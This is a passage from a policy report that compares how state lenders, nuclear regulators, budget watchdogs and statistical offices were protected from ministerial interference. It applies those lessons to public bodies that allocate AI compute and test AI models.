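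In 2012, when there was no financial crisis, the Brazilian government also used two of its largest commercial banks to expand credit. Private banks responded by lowering their interest rates, and smaller firms benefited most. More loans at the state banks went bad, but employment grew more in areas that relied heavily on those banks, and the cost per job compared well with that of other policies. *Government Banks and Interventions in Credit Markets* reports that the benefits to whole regions were considerably larger than those to individual firms, but smaller than the regional effects researchers had generally found for interventions in a crisis.

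The 2012 expansion was a political decision about overall lending. The government announced it openly, and ministers can legitimately give this kind of general direction. The policy led to more defaults as well as more jobs, but neither result shows whether officials interfered in individual loans to favour particular borrowers.

Another study, written for the World Bank, examined what happened after Brazil privatised several banks owned by state governments. Its author concludes that the evidence is more consistent with the view that these banks promoted development than with the view that they served politicians.

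BNDES, Brazil's national development bank, has a weaker record. Lazzarini, Musacchio and colleagues (2015), in *What Do State-Owned Development Banks Do?*, examined its loans to and investments in companies between 2002 and 2009. They found no consistent effect on the companies' performance or investment, except that subsidised loans reduced their financing costs. If a subsidised loan does not change how much a company invests, most of the subsidy presumably goes to the company's owners. A state lender can therefore waste money even when politicians do not choose the borrowers.

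However, the study's data came from publicly traded companies, according to an earlier version by Lazzarini, Musacchio and colleagues, *What Do Development Banks Do?*. These companies usually have other ways to raise money, so one would least expect a development bank to make a difference to them. *What Have We Learned about National Development Banks?*, a review of 48 papers on BNDES, is more positive. It finds that such lending can raise investment, exports and employment, particularly when the borrowers are small or medium-sized, but that it has trouble raising productivity. The review finds the evidence on political influence inconclusive.

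Cole notes that his results from India are compatible with earlier research by Robin Burgess and Rohini Pande, who found that opening rural bank branches reduced poverty. Farmers may benefit from having a bank nearby even if politicians influence when it lends.

### Private favours and public institutions

Private banks can also lend for political reasons, which complicates their use as a comparison group. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, in *The political economy of bank lending*, studied every commercial loan in Mexico from 2003 to 2012. When the chair of a senate committee passed to a politician from a different state, banks gave firms that gained a connection to the chair larger loans with lower interest rates, longer terms and less collateral.

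According to the World Bank's summary of this research, the banks made a net gain from these favours, worth 1.6% of their annual net income. They seem to have been buying goodwill from politicians who could affect their business. If private banks do the same elsewhere, comparing state banks with private ones will underestimate political lending at the state banks. This was probably a minor problem in Pakistan, since private banks there did no worse with politicians' firms than with other firms.

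The Mexican favours also cost the country little. According to the World Bank's summary, the economic loss from the extra defaults was 0.004% of GDP a year, while the most comparable estimate for Pakistan is 0.15% to 0.3%. The methods may differ, but a gap this large suggests that private owners limit how much bad lending they will accept. Pakistan's state banks could rely on the government to cover their losses.

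Voters may also limit political lending. Indian lending cycles were smaller in districts where more people could read, perhaps because informed voters are harder to impress with a loan just before an election. In Pakistan, a firm connected to a politician had about 10% less in loans from state banks if turnout in the politician's constituency was 10 percentage points higher. Both findings are correlations, and places with high literacy or turnout differ from others in many other ways.

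Strong institutions seem to reduce the damage from political lending more reliably than they prevent such lending. Körner and Schnabel found no harm to growth from state banks in highly developed countries, yet German savings banks lend more before elections. These results are compatible because a lending cycle worth 0.4% of a country's credit is far too small to show up in its growth rate.

### Size, timing and beneficiaries

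Political lending usually has a modest effect on total credit and a much larger one on the borrowers it favours. Elections in India raised state banks' farm lending by about 6%, while having a politician on the board raised a Pakistani firm's credit from state banks by 29% in the most careful comparison. A ministry could therefore publish reassuring totals while a few well-connected borrowers benefited greatly. These figures may overstate how common the problem is, since researchers have most reason to study countries where they already suspect it.

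Lending meant to win votes is easiest to find at election time, and write-offs are easiest to find in the months afterwards. Favours to individuals depend less on when elections are held. Khwaja and Mian found the extra lending to politicians' firms in every quarter they examined, and their data include about three years of military rule.

Who benefits depends on what politicians need. Indian state governments sent loans to marginal districts, Turkey's government helped its allies, and Pakistani politicians helped their own companies. No single check would catch all of these. For example, comparing lending in government and opposition areas would reveal the Turkish pattern but might miss the Indian one, because the ruling party had narrowly won some marginal districts and narrowly lost others.

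None of these studies found direct evidence of a politician ordering a particular loan. For the test of ministerial capture, they provide strong evidence of the effect but much weaker evidence of who asked for it and how. Researchers could detect the influence only because they could compare thousands of decisions, with the amounts, dates and often the repayments. The public knows far less about most awards of supercomputer time.

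## Which rules protected state lenders, and do they carry over to compute and testing?

Most of the rules that have protected state lenders from ministers would also suit a body that allocates compute. They suit a testing body less well, because a ministry is more likely to want a tester to keep quiet than to do it a favour. The evidence comes from four lenders: Australia's Clean Energy Finance Corporation (CEFC), the German development bank KfW, the Spanish savings banks and the US Export-Import Bank. Four cases cannot prove that any rule works, but the Australian and American lenders had determined political opponents, so their histories show which of their protections held.

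### An Australian lender that its government wanted to close

The Australian Parliament's *Clean Energy Finance Corporation Act 2012* created the CEFC to bring more finance into clean energy. The Act credited A$2 billion to the CEFC's account on 1 July each year from 2013 to 2017, and the minister had to release money whenever the CEFC requested it in the agreed way. Ministers could call back surplus cash, but it returned to the same account, so they could not spend it on anything else.

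The Act also required ministers to give the board general directions in an "investment mandate", which could cover risk, returns and the kinds of technology that qualified. But they could not use it to make the board accept or reject a particular investment, whether by an explicit order or through the mandate's likely indirect effects. They had to show the board a draft, and any comments the board made went to Parliament with the final version. Every quarter the CEFC had to publish the size, form, date, expected return and location of each new investment.

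Ministers kept the power to choose all the board's members, who were appointed for up to five years and had to have substantial expertise in fields such as banking, engineering or law. The board appointed the chief executive. Ministers could dismiss a member for misbehaviour or incapacity, or for unsatisfactory performance over "a significant period", a phrase open to interpretation.

These rules were soon tested when the Coalition, Australia's main conservative alliance, won the September 2013 election with a policy of abolishing the CEFC. According to Murdoch and Mills (2021), in *Bills Digest No. 41, 2020–21*, the Senate rejected abolition bills in 2013 and 2014, the government gave up the plan in March 2016, and a third bill lapsed the following month. By then the Act had credited A$4 billion to the CEFC, even though the government had been trying to close it. The CEFC also kept lending.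 On the day of the second rejection, it put its portfolio at about A$700 million and said it would carry on with its duties (CEFC's *The future of the Clean Energy Finance Corporation* (2014)). Thirteen months later, it had committed more than A$1.4 billion since its foundation.

The Senate probably did as much as the Act to protect the CEFC. A government with a majority in both houses could have repealed the Act and all its protections. Under the Act, the government had to win a vote in parliament before it could close the CEFC, whereas British ministers could close AISI without one.

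The government also tried to redirect the CEFC. In June 2015 the treasurer, Joe Hockey, and the finance minister, Mathias Cormann, sent the board a draft mandate that excluded "mature and established" technologies, including existing wind technology and household solar. About a third of the CEFC's investments involved small-scale solar, according to The New Daily's *Solar power funding stripped* (2015). The CEFC (2015) replied publicly that it was taking advice and would continue to look for investments as before, and that a mandate had to be consistent with the Act's purpose.

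The final version, the Australian Government's *Clean Energy Finance Corporation Investment Mandate Direction 2015 (No.2)* (2015), was much milder. It did not exclude wind or household solar, and called only for "a focus on" emerging technologies such as large-scale solar. The consultation rule had given the board five months to resist. But the governing party had also replaced Prime Minister Tony Abbott with Malcolm Turnbull in September, and that alone might explain the change.

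The board was less successful with its target return. The mandate set the CEFC a target of four to five percentage points above the interest on five-year government bonds. The chair, Jillian Broadbent (2015), warned in her published reply to ministers that this would be difficult and would require returns that the market did not offer. The Australian National Audit Office later found that the CEFC had missed its targets since 2014–15, even though ministers had lowered the main one by a percentage point by 2020. A target like this is general direction, but ministers could still use it against a board whose members they can dismiss for poor performance. There is no sign that they did so.

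After 2016 the government steered the CEFC by earmarking its money. By 2020 ministers had set up five programmes worth up to A$2.6 billion of the CEFC's A$10 billion, for purposes such as hydrogen, recycling and the Great Barrier Reef. The government also wanted the CEFC to run a A$1 billion electricity grid fund that could make loss-making investments, a bigger change that needed Parliament's approval. Much of the debate was about whether the fund would finance gas, and the bill lapsed in April 2022.

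There is little evidence that ministers ever chose individual investments. The auditors studied a sample of 23 investments and concluded that the CEFC had suitable arrangements for assessing and approving them. A separate review of the CEFC's dealings with one company, RateSetter, found no improper preference (CEFC's *Other legislation, policies and governance events*). Parliament later put a similar ban on ministers directing individual investments into the law for a new industrial fund, the National Reconstruction Fund (Australian Government 2023).

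### Ministers on the board of KfW

KfW looks much less independent on paper. Its supervisory board has 37 members, including federal ministers and members of parliament, and the finance and economics ministers take turns as chair (KfW's *Members and tasks of the Board of Supervisory Directors*). The board appoints and dismisses the bank's executives.

Several other bodies and rules limit what these politicians can do. The Federal Audit Office can examine the board's work directly, according to KfW's *Corporate Governance Report*. The finance ministry checks that the board follows the law, though this is a weak safeguard when the finance minister sits on the board. KfW's bylaws require executives to be professionally qualified. The audit committee's chair comes from the association of German cooperative banks, and the economics minister is the deputy chair (KfW's *Audit Committee*). The European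 Central Bank supervises KfW's export-finance subsidiary.

KfW also raises most of its money by selling bonds, so a finance minister cannot cut off its funding in a single budget. But the federal government guarantees those bonds, so investors have little reason to check whether KfW's individual loans go to good borrowers.

This arrangement may work partly because the board is so large and mixed. A minister who wanted a favour for one company would have to ask in front of rivals from other parties, or go around the board. This is only a plausible guess, because KfW's governance documents describe its rules, not how ministers behave. German savings banks also have politicians on their boards, and their pre-election lending is a reason for caution.

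### The Spanish savings banks

Spain's savings banks, the *cajas*, had no shareholders. Regional and local governments appointed many of their board members, and politicians also often filled seats meant for depositors or employees. By the financial crisis, the cajas made up about half of the Spanish financial system, and many had lent heavily to property developers.

Cuñat and Garicano (2010), in *Did Good Cajas Extend Bad Loans?*, examined why some cajas did worse than others. In mid-2009 the share of troubled loans ranged from under 2% to over 7%, excluding one caja that the Bank of Spain had already taken over. The share of board seats that governments formally controlled explained little of this difference. The link with the share of politicians actually on the board was unclear at first, because the three Basque cajas had some of the most political boards but lent cautiously. Once Cuñat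 and Garicano allowed for those three, cajas with more politicians on the board had more bad loans.

The chairman's background was a clearer predictor of bad loans. The table gives the estimated effect of each characteristic on the share of bad loans, with the other two characteristics and the caja's size held constant. The average share was about 4%.

| Characteristic of the chairman | Difference in bad loans |
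|---|---|
| Banking experience | 1.2 points lower |
| Postgraduate education | 1.0 point lower |
| Earlier public office | 0.8 points higher |

The third estimate is the least certain, and it loses statistical significance when public office is considered alone. The sample was only 37 cajas, and Cuñat and Garicano acknowledge that something else could explain both weak chairmen and bad loans. For example, a well-run region might choose better chairmen and also have a healthier property market. They do rule out the explanation that the troubled cajas had taken bigger risks for bigger profits, because the characteristics associated with bad loans were also associated with lower returns before the crisis.

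Spain reformed the governance of the cajas in 2010, after they had already made the bad loans. LSE's *Addressing significant hidden factor behind Spain's failed banks* quotes a senior official as saying that these findings contributed to the move towards more professional and independent boards.

### Empty seats at the Export-Import Bank

The US Export-Import Bank helps foreign customers buy American goods. Its board has five voting members and needs a quorum of three to approve large deals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Export-Import Bank* (2019), the bank's charter lapsed on 1 July 2015 and its board lost its quorum on 20 July. Congress renewed the charter that December, but the board did not have three members again until 8 May 2019. For almost four years, with few exceptions, the bank could not approve longer-term deals above $10 million.

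The bank later told Congress that it had not been "a significant provider" of medium- and long-term export credit in 2018, as Neil Bradley of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, pointed out. By the time the Senate confirmed three new directors, deals worth almost $40 billion were waiting, according to bank figures in the Los Angeles Times (2019). Some conservative Republicans, who opposed the bank as corporate welfare, had failed to stop Congress from renewing its charter, but they got much of what they wanted because the seats were empty.

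Nobody had to order the bank to refuse a loan, change its purpose or cut its budget. Congress has since tried to prevent a repeat. If the board lacks a quorum for 120 consecutive days during a president's term, government officials join the remaining members on a temporary board. That board can approve deals but cannot change the bank's policies (Congressional Research Service). This should keep the bank working, but it also lets a president who leaves seats empty for long enough have officials make the lending decisions.

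### What seems to have protected them

The case for funding lenders beyond a single budget is fairly strong, because the Clean Energy Finance Corporation (CEFC) kept receiving money under a government that wanted to abolish it. The ban on ministers directing individual investments also has a good record at the CEFC, though it is hard to tell whether ministers obeyed it or simply had no interest in particular wind farms. The publication rules would have made any favouritism easier to spot.

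The Spanish evidence on professional boards suggests that the person in charge matters more than how seats are formally divided. The American case shows that even a carefully designed board is useless if its seats are left empty.

Outside supervision has the most mixed record. Australian auditors could reassure Parliament about how the CEFC chose its investments, but the Bank of Spain supervised the cajas and did not prevent their bad lending. All these lenders also operated under laws that a minister could not change alone, which may matter as much as any single rule.

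### Free compute as a subsidy

Publicly funded compute resembles cheap credit because both are scarce and offered below market price. Both attract more applicants than can be served, so whoever chooses among them has a valuable favour to give.

The Australian mandate of 2015 offers a way to measure that favour, because it defines the concession in a loan as the difference between the loan's present value at market rates and at the rate charged. For compute, the equivalent is the market price of the hours minus what the user pays, which is often nothing.

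Suppose a project receives 1,000 processors for three months, which is 1,000 × 2,190, or 2.19 million processor-hours. Rental prices depend on the chip and contract length, so the table values this time at two assumed prices, $2 and $4 an hour. It compares the results with a $100 million loan at three percentage points below the market rate.

| Award | Calculation | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Compute at $2 an hour | 2.19 million × $2 | $4.4 million |
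| Compute at $4 an hour | 2.19 million × $4 | $8.8 million |
| Loan, one year | $100 million × 3% | $3.0 million |
| Loan, five years, repaid at the end | $3 million a year, discounted at 8% | $12.0 million |

At prices above $1.37 an hour, the three months of compute are worth more than a year's subsidy on the loan. At $2 an hour, they are worth as much as a year's subsidy on a $146 million loan. The compute may be worth less to a user who would never have paid the market price, but the subsidy may also be worth less to a borrower who would not have borrowed at the market rate.

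Comparing compute awards with subsidized loans gives some idea of how much scrutiny an award deserves. Staff at the Export-Import Bank can now approve deals below $25 million without the board. With a three-point discount on interest, a $25 million loan carries a yearly subsidy of $750,000, enough to buy 375,000 processor-hours at $2 each. The largest awards on Britain's main routes are 1 million to 1.4 million hours, about 2.7 to 3.7 times that amount.

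A loan also puts much more money at risk. The lender in the example plans to give away $3 million a year but could lose most of the $100 million, and that loss would appear in its accounts. A compute body gives away the whole value of the award, and its accounts look the same whether the project succeeded or failed.

### How well the rules fit

The table takes the five rules in turn. Several of the entries need more explanation, particularly those for testing.

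| Rule for lenders | Compute body | Testing body |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers set aims but do not direct single loans | Good fit: they can choose research priorities without choosing recipients | Partial fit: with so few developers, a general aim can single one out |
| Funding lasts beyond one budget | Partial fit: chips age and users repay nothing | Partial fit: a multi-year grant is possible, but bonds are not |
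| Board members have relevant expertise | Good fit, though many experts will also be applicants | Good fit, though many experts have worked for the developers |
| Outsiders supervise the body | Good fit: an auditor can compare scores with awards | Partial fit: a supervisor may need access to secret results |
| The body publishes every decision | Good fit: it can list recipients, hours and purposes | Partial fit: some findings are dangerous to publish |

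The funding rules carry over least well to compute. A lender can reuse the money when loans are repaid, and the CEFC had received A$1.66 billion in repayments by mid-2020. A supercomputer only loses value, so even a compute body with ten years of running costs in the bank will soon have to ask a minister for new machines. It could pay for them by selling some computing time to companies, but that would leave less for researchers who cannot afford commercial prices.

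The ban on ministers directing individual cases also needs careful wording. A minister could get around a simple promise not to choose recipients by setting a priority so narrow that only one company met it, such as building a large language model in a particular city. The Australian ban would probably cover this, because it applies to indirect requirements and likely effects as well as explicit orders.

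Compute otherwise resembles credit in many ways, including having supporters who will defend it. The solar industry protested in 2015 when the CEFC's draft mandate threatened its loans, and American exporters lobbied for years to have the Export-Import Bank's board filled. Universities and startups that depend on a public supercomputer have the same reason to complain if a minister disrupts it.

### Why testing is different

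The findings of a testing body mostly benefit members of the public who will never know about them. If a test does not take place, no customer has a $40 billion order held up.

A politician who wants a cheap loan for a friend needs someone to approve an application, sign a contract and pay out money, but one who wants to keep a finding quiet may only need its release to go unapproved. The Australian ban stops ministers from blocking an investment as well as from requiring one. A similar rule for testers could forbid ministers to require or prevent a particular test or report, but it would not help much against a minister who gave no order and left a post vacant or a draft unread.

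This makes the Export-Import Bank the most relevant of the four lenders for testing. When the bank could not act, large loans stopped, which at least protected taxpayers from bad ones, but dangerous models can still go on sale when a testing body cannot act. If a board had to approve every report, empty seats could prevent the body from issuing any for years. CAISI's vacant director's post has not had this formal effect, because the director of NIST has been able to do the job.

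Only a handful of companies make frontier models, so a general instruction about testing could also have much the same effect as an order about a single test. A minister can tell a lender with thousands of borrowers to support small firms without anyone knowing which ones will benefit. But an instruction to concentrate testing on foreign models, or to skip those that the armed forces use, may in practice decide how one or two companies are treated.

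Testers also have less leverage over companies than lenders do. A company that wants cheap credit has to apply for it and hand over its accounts, but in Britain and the United States a developer can decline a test and still sell its model. So a ministry may be able to protect a company without interfering with the testers, as long as it never asks the company to cooperate.

A testing body cannot issue bonds as KfW does, because its reports earn no income to repay investors. It could charge developers for tests, but then it would depend on the companies it was judging. The CEFC was also mostly barred from borrowing, but it was protected because Parliament had committed public money to it years in advance. A testing body could be funded in the same way, and would need far less money.

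### Warning signs without defaults

Default rates are an imperfect warning even for banks. Santos (2014) shows that few Spanish borrowers were behind on their payments in the first decade of the euro, when the banks made most of the bad property loans. Rising house prices hid the poor quality of the loans and the flaws in how the cajas were run. In India, politically timed write-offs made bad debts fall. A good substitute should therefore warn earlier than defaults do and be harder for politicians to manipulate.

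For compute, the most useful sign of capture is probably the gap between reviewers' rankings and the final awards. Suppose officials depart from the ranking five times in a year, and 10% of the applicants who might have benefited have ties to the governing party. If officials chose without regard to those ties, the chance that at least four of the five beneficiaries would have them is about one in 2,200. An auditor who found four would have good reason to ask officials for an explanation, though there could be an innocent one.

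This check fails if the reviewers themselves are biased, or if ministers have already excluded the unwelcome projects by choosing the priorities. Other signs could help to fill these gaps:

- awards that cluster before elections or ministerial visits
- recipients that leave much of their time unused
- well-connected companies that win public compute but cannot raise private money

The last of these draws on research in Pakistan that compared public and private loans to the same firms. It would not suit academic projects, which private investors usually ignore for good reasons.

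The signs of capture are different for testing bodies. One is how long the body takes to publish a result after finishing a test, particularly if reports that embarrass the government take longer. Another is the number of serious faults that users or other testers find in models the body has already tested. A rising number could mean that the ministry is holding back findings, but it could also mean that the tests are poor or that models are changing faster than the tests.

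All these signs are harder to read when there are few cases. Suppose a testing body normally publishes half of its reports but has released only three of ten on a company that the government favours. If each report had an even chance of publication, three or fewer would be published about 17% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the company was treated differently. The same proportions across 1,000 bank loans would be overwhelming evidence. Statistical tests that can detect political bias in a bank's lending will therefore often miss it in a testing body's reports, and an investigator may have to examine the drafts and correspondence behind individual reports.

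## Which arrangements kept other publicly funded expert bodies independent?

Legal protection has helped regulators a little on average, and separating a body from the officials who promote its industry has helped in some cases. The bodies that kept publishing through a conflict usually had a fixed timetable and outsiders who would have noticed a missing report. The evidence comes from safety regulators, budget watchdogs and statistical offices, and from studies of regulators across Western Europe. The safety regulators are the most like AI testers in that several of them started out alongside officials whose job was to promote the industry.

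### Japan's nuclear regulator

When the Fukushima accident happened in March 2011, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. World Nuclear News' *New Japanese regulator takes over* reports that a separate Nuclear Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office oversaw NISA. Having this second safety body outside METI did not prevent the accident.

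Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up an independent commission under the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which reported in July 2012. It called the Fukushima nuclear accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the company that ran the plant. It found, for example, that NISA, the nuclear regulator, knew about safety measures the United States had ordered after the attacks of 11 September 2001 but did not pass them on to TEPCO. The commission thought these measures might have prevented the accident if TEPCO had adopted them.

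The commission mostly described capture by industry, but NISA was part of METI, so regulating strictly would also have meant working against its own ministry's policy. The commission recommended that a new regulator be independent of the government bodies that promote nuclear power, of the operators and of politics.

On 15 June 2012, three weeks before the commission reported, the lower house of the Diet passed a bill to create a new regulator. Two opposition parties had revised the government's draft to make the regulator an "Article 3 committee", a type of government agency with strong independence (Sawada 2012, *Easy Establishment of Japan's Nuclear Regulatory Agency Won't Be Permitted*). One of the two, the Liberal Democratic Party, returned to power that December and had to govern with the stronger regulator in place.

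The law attached Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) to the Environment Ministry and provided that its chairman and commissioners would exercise their authority independently, using their own expertise. APLN's *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima* (2020) describes independence as the most important part of the reform, but adds that Japan brought together scattered regulatory duties and made the regulator more transparent.

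The separation from METI was less complete among the staff. The government had promised a "no-return" rule to stop officials from going back to the ministries that favoured nuclear power. Sekine's *METI ties to continue at new nuclear regulatory agency* reports that the rule would cover only seven senior officials out of 485 staff. The others could expect to work for METI again, which gave them a reason not to annoy it.

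The law also required a review after three years and required the government to consider moving the NRA to the Cabinet Office. The NRA's foreign advisers worried that this would bring closer political oversight, according to The Japan Times' *Foreign advisers fear for loss of nuclear regulator's independence* (2015). The government did not move it. Before the review, the nuclear industry's association, JAIF, had praised the NRA for "strictly maintaining its independence". Leniency probably doesn't explain the praise, because the NRA had kept most of Japan's reactors shut for years.

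The NRA's later record is mixed. In 2014 the government appointed Satoru Tanaka, a nuclear engineer who had received money from the industry, as a commissioner. In 2023 the commissioners voted four to one to accept a government policy that would let some reactors run for more than 60 years. But in 2024 the NRA refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. This was its first refusal under the new standards, and it came when the government wanted more nuclear power. In January 2026 the campaign group CNIC argued in *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* that recent events had again cast doubt on the NRA's independence from the operators.

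### American nuclear power and offshore drilling

The United States separated nuclear promotion from nuclear safety in 1974. Since 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission had both encouraged civilian nuclear power and regulated it. Congress abolished the commission, gave its research and development work to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department, and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Five commissioners run the new body on staggered five-year terms, and no more than three can come from one party.

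The new commission inherited the old agency's regulatory staff. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential inquiry under John Kemeny found signs that, despite Congress's reorganisation, the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulator, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

Separation also did little to protect the commission from the president. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson, before his term ended. Hanson said he was dismissed without cause. The White House replied that organisations work better when their leaders share the same goals, but Congress had designed the commission to include both parties.

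The Minerals Management Service had three conflicting jobs. It leased seabed for drilling, collected billions of dollars in revenue from the leases and policed safety on the rigs. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and started the Gulf of Mexico oil spill. A month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency split into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue.

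All three stayed in the Interior Department, so one secretary was still responsible for both leasing and safety. A presidential commission on the spill wanted stronger protection for the safety body, including a director with technical expertise and a fixed term, but Congress did not create such a post. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the restructuring had not dealt with long-standing weaknesses in investigations and enforcement.

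These cases support separation as a first step. After separation, the manager who signs off a safety report no longer has a sales target to meet. But if the same minister supervises both halves, as at Interior, the minister has the conflict of interest instead. And if a new regulator inherits all its staff, they may keep their old loyalties.

### Budget watchdogs

The work of fiscal councils and statistical offices is closer to that of an AI testing body, because they mostly produce information the government may not want to hear. They also have few formal powers. A fiscal council checks the government's budget plans and forecasts, but ministers can usually ignore it if they are willing to be criticized for it.

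Hungary created a Fiscal Council in 2009, with its own staff of analysts and three members elected by parliament for nine-year terms. Viktor Orbán's government took office in May 2010 with a two-thirds majority in parliament. The council, chaired by the economist George Kopits, criticised the new government's 2011 budget. Around the end of 2010, the government removed almost all the council's funding, disbanded its staff and replaced its members.

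Hungary still had a Fiscal Council afterwards, and on paper it was more powerful, because the new constitution let it veto the budget in some circumstances. But its members were now the governor of the central bank, the head of the State Audit Office and a chairman chosen by the president, and it no longer had its team of analysts. The loss of staff probably mattered more than the new veto, because the council needed analysts to check figures.

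Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has fared better. It began work in 2010, and an Act of 2011 gave it a right to the government information it needs and complete discretion over how it carries out its duties. The chancellor nominates its leading members, but the House of Commons Treasury Committee must approve their appointment and any dismissal. The OBR must also publish at least two forecasts a year.

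In September 2022 Chancellor Kwasi Kwarteng bypassed the OBR by announcing large tax cuts without asking it for a forecast, although it had offered to prepare one. Investors sold British government bonds, and they and others cited the missing forecast as one reason for their loss of confidence. Within weeks Kwarteng had lost his job and the government had reversed most of the tax cuts.

The episode showed that the duty to publish had a gap, since the chancellor decided when to commission a forecast. Parliament closed much of this gap in 2024 by requiring the OBR to assess very large tax or spending measures even if the government announces them without asking for an assessment. It is hard to know whether Parliament would have done this without the turmoil in the bond market.

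### Official statistics

Andreas Georgiou, a former International Monetary Fund official, took over Greece's statistical office in August 2010. His office put the government's 2009 deficit at 15.4% of GDP, up from an earlier estimate of 13.6%. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, accepted the new figure and the ones that followed. But Greek critics accused Georgiou of inflating the deficit to justify harsh spending cuts, and prosecutors pursued him for years.

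The courts eventually dropped the most serious charges, but in 2017 an appeal court gave Georgiou a two-year suspended sentence for not putting the figures to a vote of his office's board. European statistical standards make the head of the office responsible for deciding what to publish, so following them had exposed him to prosecution in Greece. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had denied him a fair trial.

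Eurostat's support helped preserve the figures, but it could not spare Georgiou the trials. Another statistician who watched the trials might well decide that an honest revision was too dangerous. In the publishing condition used earlier, an outside ally who confirms the numbers makes suppression less useful, but L, the loss to the person who publishes, can remain very high.

On 1 August 2025 Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Earlier that day the bureau had reported job growth of only 73,000 for July and cut its estimates for the previous two months by 258,000. Trump claimed without evidence that McEntarfer had rigged the figures. The law sets a four-year term for the commissioner but allows the president to end it early, so it gave her almost no protection.

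The bureau still published bad news in its next report, five weeks later, which showed only 22,000 new jobs in August and revised June's small gain to a loss. Career staff compile the figures, and the bureau announces release dates long in advance, so a new commissioner cannot easily suppress a figure. Trump's first choice to replace McEntarfer, E. J. Antoni, had publicly criticised the bureau. Economists on the left and right objected to him, and the White House withdrew the nomination in September.

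The labour bureau's release calendar matters a great deal because investors wait for the jobs report every month, and a missing one is news within minutes. CAISI's halt was much harder to notice because it has no such calendar. But a calendar doesn't protect quality. In the first half of 2025 the bureau stopped collecting prices in a few cities because it lacked staff, yet it published its inflation figures for the next few months on time. A calendar also doesn't help when funding stops. During the government shutdown that autumn, the bureau published September's inflation report late and cancelled October's.

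### How researchers measure actual independence

Case studies tend to be about bodies that got into trouble. To find out whether legal protection usually works, researchers need a measure of independence that they can also apply to little-known bodies. They cannot directly observe private pressure from ministers, so they often look at how long agency heads keep their jobs.

Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, collected the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 regulatory agencies in 17 West European countries. The agencies covered seven fields, from financial markets to food safety. Hanretty and Koop combined two measures, which researchers had first used for central banks:

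- **Vulnerability** is the share of changes of government that a change of agency head followed within six months.
- **Turnover** is one divided by the average number of years that a head stays.

On the first measure, vulnerability, Greece's financial markets regulator, for example, scored 20%, because only one of the country's five changes of government in the period was followed by a new head within six months. In that case, in 2004, the new government replaced the entire board. The average vulnerability across all the agencies was 9%. The average turnover score of 0.19 means that heads typically stayed for a little over five years.

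A head may leave for a better job or because of illness, and an obedient head may stay for decades. Hanretty and Koop looked for obedience among the 26 heads who had lasted 12 years or more and found little sign of it. For example, Valfrid Paulsson, who ran Sweden's environment agency, successfully opposed a government plan to dam a river. But this check covers only the longest careers, so a head who gives way for five years and then retires will still count as independent.

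The six-month limit creates another problem, as the fiscal and statistical cases show.

| Head | Government took office | Head left | Would the vulnerability measure count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kopits, Hungary | May 2010 | About 7 months later, when the government replaced the council | No |
| Georgiou, Greece | January 2015 | Just over 6 months later, at the end of his term | No |
| McEntarfer, United States | January 2025 | 6 months and 12 days later, by dismissal | No |
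| Richard Hughes, OBR | July 2024 | Almost 17 months later, by resignation | No |

The turnover measure would miss two of the clearest cases of political removal in recent years by only weeks. It would also show nothing unusual about Georgiou, who served his full five years while prosecutors investigated him. Hughes resigned in December 2025 because the OBR had accidentally released its budget report early. A few days before, he had embarrassed the chancellor by publishing a letter about the timing of the OBR's forecasts. The measure would count his resignation as evidence against the OBR's independence, although the official reason was a technical failure.

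Maggetti used a broader set of indicators for a smaller group of 16 regulators. *The independence of regulatory authorities* describes these indicators, which include how often people move between the agency and politics, how much contact the two have, who influences the agency's budget and organisation, and how partisan the appointments are. They reflect daily pressure more closely than a list of departure dates does, but they take far more work for each agency and require more judgements from the researcher.

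### Does legal protection make a difference?

Hanretty and Koop found that stronger legal protection modestly reduced vulnerability. They estimate that an increase of one standard deviation lowered it by about four percentage points, which is substantial next to the average of 9%. A similar increase in the rule of law, roughly the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, lowered vulnerability by six or seven points.

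Expert bodies were also less vulnerable where there were more "veto players", meaning parties or institutions whose agreement a government needs before it can act. A coalition government, for example, may struggle to agree on whom to punish. Hungary in 2010 was at the other extreme, because one political alliance could change the constitution alone.

The estimates also suggest that legal reform has limits. Hanretty and Koop calculated that, to make its financial regulator as independent as Germany's, Greece would have to become as law-abiding as Norway and give the regulator nearly the strongest legal protection in the sample.

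Their result is somewhat fragile. When they counted departures within nine or 12 months of a change of government instead of six, the effect of legal protection was no longer statistically significant by the usual standards. A longer limit includes more political removals, such as McEntarfer's, but also more ordinary retirements, so it is unclear which limit gives the more accurate estimate.

Maggetti was more sceptical, concluding that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority were more independent than their statutes suggested. Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator had strong formal protection but much less independence in practice.

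The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Something can make an outcome more likely without being necessary or sufficient for it, as a seat belt does for surviving a crash. Maggetti's 16 agencies also showed a weak positive link between the two kinds of independence, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could have been strong or even negative. A sample of this size is enough to show that exceptions exist, but too small to estimate the average effect with much precision.

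The evidence on appointments is less reassuring, because Ennser-Jedenastik found many more party appointees at better-protected agencies. In the least protected fifth of agencies, 14% of top appointees had ties to a governing party, compared with 35% in the most protected fifth. After allowing for the agency's size and age, the country and other factors, Ennser-Jedenastik estimated that the chance of such an appointment rose from 3% at the weakest level of protection to more than 25% at the strongest. The odds were almost three times as high for agency heads as for other senior posts.

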